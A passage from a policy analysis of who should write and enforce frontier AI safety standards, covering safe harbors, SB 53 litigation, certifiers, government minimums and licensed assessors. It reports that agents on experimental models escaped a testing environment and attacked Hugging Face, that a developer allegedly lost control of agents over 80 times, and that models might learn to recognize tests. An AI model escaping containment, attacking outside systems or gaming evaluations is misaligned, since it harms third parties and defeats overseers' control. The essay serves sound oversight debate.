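| Rebuttable presumption of care | The patients have to disprove Larkfield's care. | It probably lets them do so. |
| Safe harbor from punitive damages only | Larkfield can't owe punitive damages. | The patients can still use it to win compensation. |
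| Full safe harbor | Larkfield wins. | It makes no difference. |
| Full safe harbor with an exception for known dangers | Larkfield wins unless it knew of the danger. | Larkfield loses the protection. |

Under the full safe harbor, Larkfield would have no legal reason to spend $4 million on the fix and good reason to oppose any correction to the test in the standards committee. The exception for known dangers could address this, but Larkfield could keep its protection by never running the disguised test, so its engineers would come under pressure not to look. Ordinary negligence handles this better because it also covers dangers that a careful company would have discovered. A safe harbor could do the same by protecting a developer only if it neither knew nor should have known that the standard was inadequate, but it would then give developers little more protection than they would have without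 it.

### AI lawsuits since SB 53

No court is known to have decided a claim based on SB 53 or on a framework that a developer published under it. The law's first serious controversy came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). It also said it had been clarifying ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary safety policy at issue (Fortune, 2026). California officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating. A developer that writes its own rules can write them ambiguously, and a prosecutor would then have to prove what a commitment meant as well as that the developer broke it.

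In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's testing environment, reached the Internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's computer crime law. It also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The computer crime law covers people who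 access a computer "knowingly", so LASST will have to show that OpenAI did so, although the company says it found out afterward. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an attack on someone else's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling on it is known.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly for allegedly misleading parents and other users about the safety of its products. The states also cite what OpenAI admitted about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

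On November 12 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from developing their most advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings by the companies' own leaders and a passage from Anthropic's stock market filing on how much harm an AI catastrophe could do. A day later, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The request is unlikely to succeed, because judges rarely shut down the research of an entire industry. The practice of quoting companies' own warnings is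 more likely to last, and anything a developer publishes about its risks, including in a legally required framework, may be quoted in a complaint.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

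The accusation closely resembles a violation of SB 53, which forbids publishing a safety promise and then breaking it. But on its first page the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has apparently not explained this choice publicly, but a few reasons are plausible. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack. The policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not have been in its SB 53 framework. The older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change its testing.

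The older law could produce larger penalties than SB 53, even though it allows $2,500 per violation and SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Bonta would need 400 violations to match one maximum SB 53 fine, and he would pass that number quickly if a court counted each misled user as a violation.

OpenAI seems to agree that SB 53 had gaps. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Another developer's lawsuit could weaken SB 53. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that a different California law violates the First Amendment by requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could affect other disclosure laws too. If a court struck down SB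 53's duty to publish a framework on the same grounds, Larkfield could keep its safety rules private, and California would have no published commitments to enforce against it.

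## Proposals for who should write and approve the standards

Almost everyone in this debate wants AI developers' technical knowledge to go into safety standards. They disagree about who should turn that knowledge into rules and who should be able to reject those rules. Some proposals rely on private committees, and others on a regulator that writes every minimum requirement itself. Several give much of the work to paid assessors.

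### Private committees and competing certifiers

Mueller and Yoo would have private consensus bodies write the standards, with some government support. Their best argument is that no agency could be an ideal regulator either. It would have to be expert, fast, cheap and accountable to voters, and these qualities conflict. For example, the procedures that make an agency accountable also slow it down. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an ideal nobody can achieve. A committee with too many company engineers could still do better than the agency Congress would actually create.

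But the comparison also has to assume a realistic committee. Mueller and Yoo expect private bodies to adapt faster than governments, yet ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard. They also mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and don't consider most combinations of the two. Even if a private committee does better than a traditional regulator, it might do worse than a committee whose drafts an agency can reject, as in the power grid.

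Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies instead of relying on a single committee. A developer could ask one of them to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, while developers that chose not to be certified would remain open to those lawsuits. Each body could use its own tests, so nobody would have to know in advance which tests were best, a question on which experts still disagree. Ball also prefers regulating companies to regulating individual models, partly because developers now update models almost weekly.

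The main objection is that developers would be the certifiers' customers, while the public would bear much of the harm from a lax certificate. Suppose three certifiers allow 1, 10 and 50 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests, and their certificates give the same legal protection. Larkfield would have little reason to choose the strictest. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. But officials would have to judge which limits were too loose, so the plan still depends on government expertise. Competition might also reveal less about safety than Ball hopes, because catastrophes are too rare to show which certifier's clients are safest.

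The legal protection could also harm victims of misuse. The criminal who used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital was misusing it, so if Larkfield had held a certificate, the injured patients might have had no claim, even though Larkfield's engineers knew the test was inadequate.

### What developers have offered

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give the government a bigger role by requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI has an advantage over a committee of developers because it sells no models and could test every company's in the same way. But CAISI could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology objected, so the developer would still decide how much risk was acceptable.

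On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory approach. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".

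Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The accord has no legal force and names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). A company that ignored it would not violate any statute, though a state might cite the broken promise in a consumer protection suit.

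The accord is also weak on what auditors should check. Their task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That would catch a model that broke out of its testing environment, but not one that worked as intended and whose designers had accepted too much risk. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments and would presumably gain from an accreditation requirement, but the accord does leave her question open.

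*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force added on December 3. By December 31 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they could start a month before the companies have to write the standards they might audit against.

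The main argument for the accord is speed. Its deadline for hiring auditors was three months after the signing. If Congress passed the July FRONTIER Act on January 1, 2027, and the government licensed the first assessor on the day its licensing rules were due, Larkfield could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire one. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary audits could at least give assessors some practice before a law required audits, if the companies let them see enough to learn from.

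### Minimums written by the government

Two weeks before the accord, twenty organizations took the opposite position in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked that any law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their reasons were that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The letter doesn't specify which agency would write the standards or where it would find the experts.

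Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the signers, has a more detailed plan. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts that developers have the deepest expertise but insists that "input is different from authorship". A federal regulator would study companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and inspection results. It would then set minimum standards for every developer's framework and update them on a fixed cycle, though the plan doesn't say how long. The plan would cover companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Complying would not give them a safe harbor.

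The regulator could not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle, but it could raise the minimum when one company showed that a stronger measure was feasible. If Larkfield proved that it could keep its model to 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, the regulator could require Tarn and Oxbow to move toward that limit. But Larkfield might then keep quiet about a safeguard it wasn't sure it wanted to maintain forever. It might also advertise an expensive safeguard mainly because Oxbow couldn't afford it. The regulator would have to recognize both tactics.

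Written government standards may also be better than what developers face now. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing system in the MONITOR Act as formalizing the administration's current approach. Developers can't prepare for an unwritten test, and the public can't tell whether it is too lax. Even critics of government-written standards might prefer a published text to unwritten criteria.

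### Licensed assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' July FRONTIER Act would leave much of the technical writing to licensed assessors, the independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing would work as follows:

1. An organization submits a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan covers the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them current, and who would do the work.
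2. The Under Secretary can license the organization only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.
3. Each of the largest developers hires an IVO and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
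5. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if technology makes its methods obsolete.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the best case for this design. Congress would not have to put today's tests into a statute, so assessors could replace a bad test without waiting for a new law. King also expects licenses to attract good people, including former engineers from AI companies. He traces the design to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

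Representative Trahan's revised bill still relies on IVOs, but Hashim and colleagues do not report whether it keeps the July bill's rules on submitting methods, proving independence and losing a license over obsolete methods.

Under the July bill, private assessors instead of developers would write the tests used to judge developers, and the government would approve or reject each assessor's methods. This is an improvement over a trade association's standard, but developers would keep some influence because they would choose and pay their assessors. King argues that no developer would want an assessor known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. A developer might also avoid one known for finding problems. If six developers shared three assessors equally, each assessor would have two clients, so losing a developer such as Larkfield would cost an assessor about half its fees.

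The July bill includes one useful check on leniency. An IVO loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to record problems their clients would prefer to leave out.

ARI would go further by passing fees through a fund that the regulator runs and capping the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. A cap is hard to apply with so few potential clients. Under a 20 percent cap, an IVO with no other business would need at least five clients, so if six developers each hired one IVO, they could support only one IVO in total. ARI's plan leaves room for more IVOs because developers would hire separate ones for separate risks.

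The July bill also settles part of the question of acceptable risk. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so its safeguards would count as adequate. A $4 million fix that halved that chance would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but the definition, read literally, would not require it. Under Judge Hand's formula, Larkfield would be careless to skip the fix. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments might close this gap.

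The rule on obsolete methods addresses a worry raised in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. But IVOs may use similar methods. If models learned to recognize a test that all three IVOs relied on, the Under Secretary would have to revoke every license, leaving no IVO to carry out assessments. She might therefore put off admitting that the test was obsolete. Giving IVOs a short period to replace the test would make the rule easier to use.

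### Whether the government has the staff

Opponents of government-written standards object that agencies lack the people to write them. CAISI's current staff size and budget are not known, so it is hard to tell how much it would have to grow. King points out that CAISI also has no legal power to regulate. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, though Congress would have had to provide the money separately. That is 2.5 percent of the $4 billion a year that Larkfield spends on AI. At $500,000 per employee, including overhead, $100 million a year would pay for 200 people if CAISI bought no computing power.

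Two hundred people could probably write and maintain a set of tests, but examining every developer takes more work. ARI's plan has five categories of risk, so six developers would need 30 examinations per cycle. At first the government would do all of them. In the second phase, an IVO would also examine each developer for each risk, but the government would still do its own 30 and supervise the IVOs. Its workload would fall only in the third phase, when two IVOs would do most of the work. ARI expects the volume of work to be a bigger constraint than competence, and suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

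The objection also applies to the alternatives. To license an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate. That takes much of the expertise needed to write a plan, though less time. If the government can't tell a good test from a bad one, hiring private assessors doesn't solve the problem and makes it harder to see. The Interior Department relied on the oil industry's engineers before 2010 because of a similar lack of expertise.

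### What each safeguard would cost

Most of these proposals could borrow safeguards from one another.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agency approval, with power to amend | Weak standards and unlawful delegation | Expert staff and some delay |
| Fallback text written by government | Committees that stall | Writing a text that may never apply |
| Balanced voting | Industry control of the limit | Slower agreement and a shortage of qualified outsiders |
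| Public funding for outside experts | Unequal time and money | About $300,000 a year per expert |
| Free access | Law that people can't read | Lost sales |
| Expiry dates | Obsolete tests | Rushed renewals or gaps |
| Emergency updates | Defects that can't wait | Mistakes and political pressure |

Agency approval is probably the most effective safeguard, because it is the only one that can stop a weak standard after a committee has agreed on it. An agency with the power to amend can also save time by fixing one bad clause without sending the whole draft back. But officials could introduce technical mistakes, so they should publish their changes for comment first, except in an emergency.

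A fallback text changes how companies bargain. Larkfield, Tarn and Oxbow prefer limits of 1, 10 and 50 dangerous answers. Without a fallback, Oxbow could hold out for 50. If the law imposed a limit of 5 unless all three agreed on another, Larkfield would veto anything looser and Oxbow would veto anything stricter, so the limit would stay at 5. Under majority voting, however, Tarn and Oxbow could replace 5 with 10. The fallback therefore works best when an agency must also approve the committee's choice.

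Balanced voting should be paired with public funding, because an outsider with a vote but no time to read the drafts will tend to follow whoever explains them. Six outside experts at $300,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year. A compulsory fee of $300,000 on each of six developers could cover this, and that amount is trivial for companies of their size. If officials chose the experts, they might choose agreeable ones, so consumer groups, unions and universities should nominate some of them.

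Free access is the cheapest safeguard, because a frontier AI standard would have so few buyers.

ARI proposes that its entire system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. This would force a review, but companies that disliked the rules could end them just by delaying the vote. An expiry date for a single test is safer, especially if a fallback text replaces the test when it lapses.

The emergency powers in current proposals would mostly be used to stop dangerous models instead of fixing bad tests. ARI's emergency orders would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. Neither these orders nor the Commerce Secretary's suspensions under the July FRONTIER Act would replace a defective test that other developers still use, so a law would need a separate power to issue temporary tests.

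Officials who can update a law should also be able to tighten it, not only loosen it. King criticizes the July bill for letting the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If Oxbow found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the new model could fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower it.
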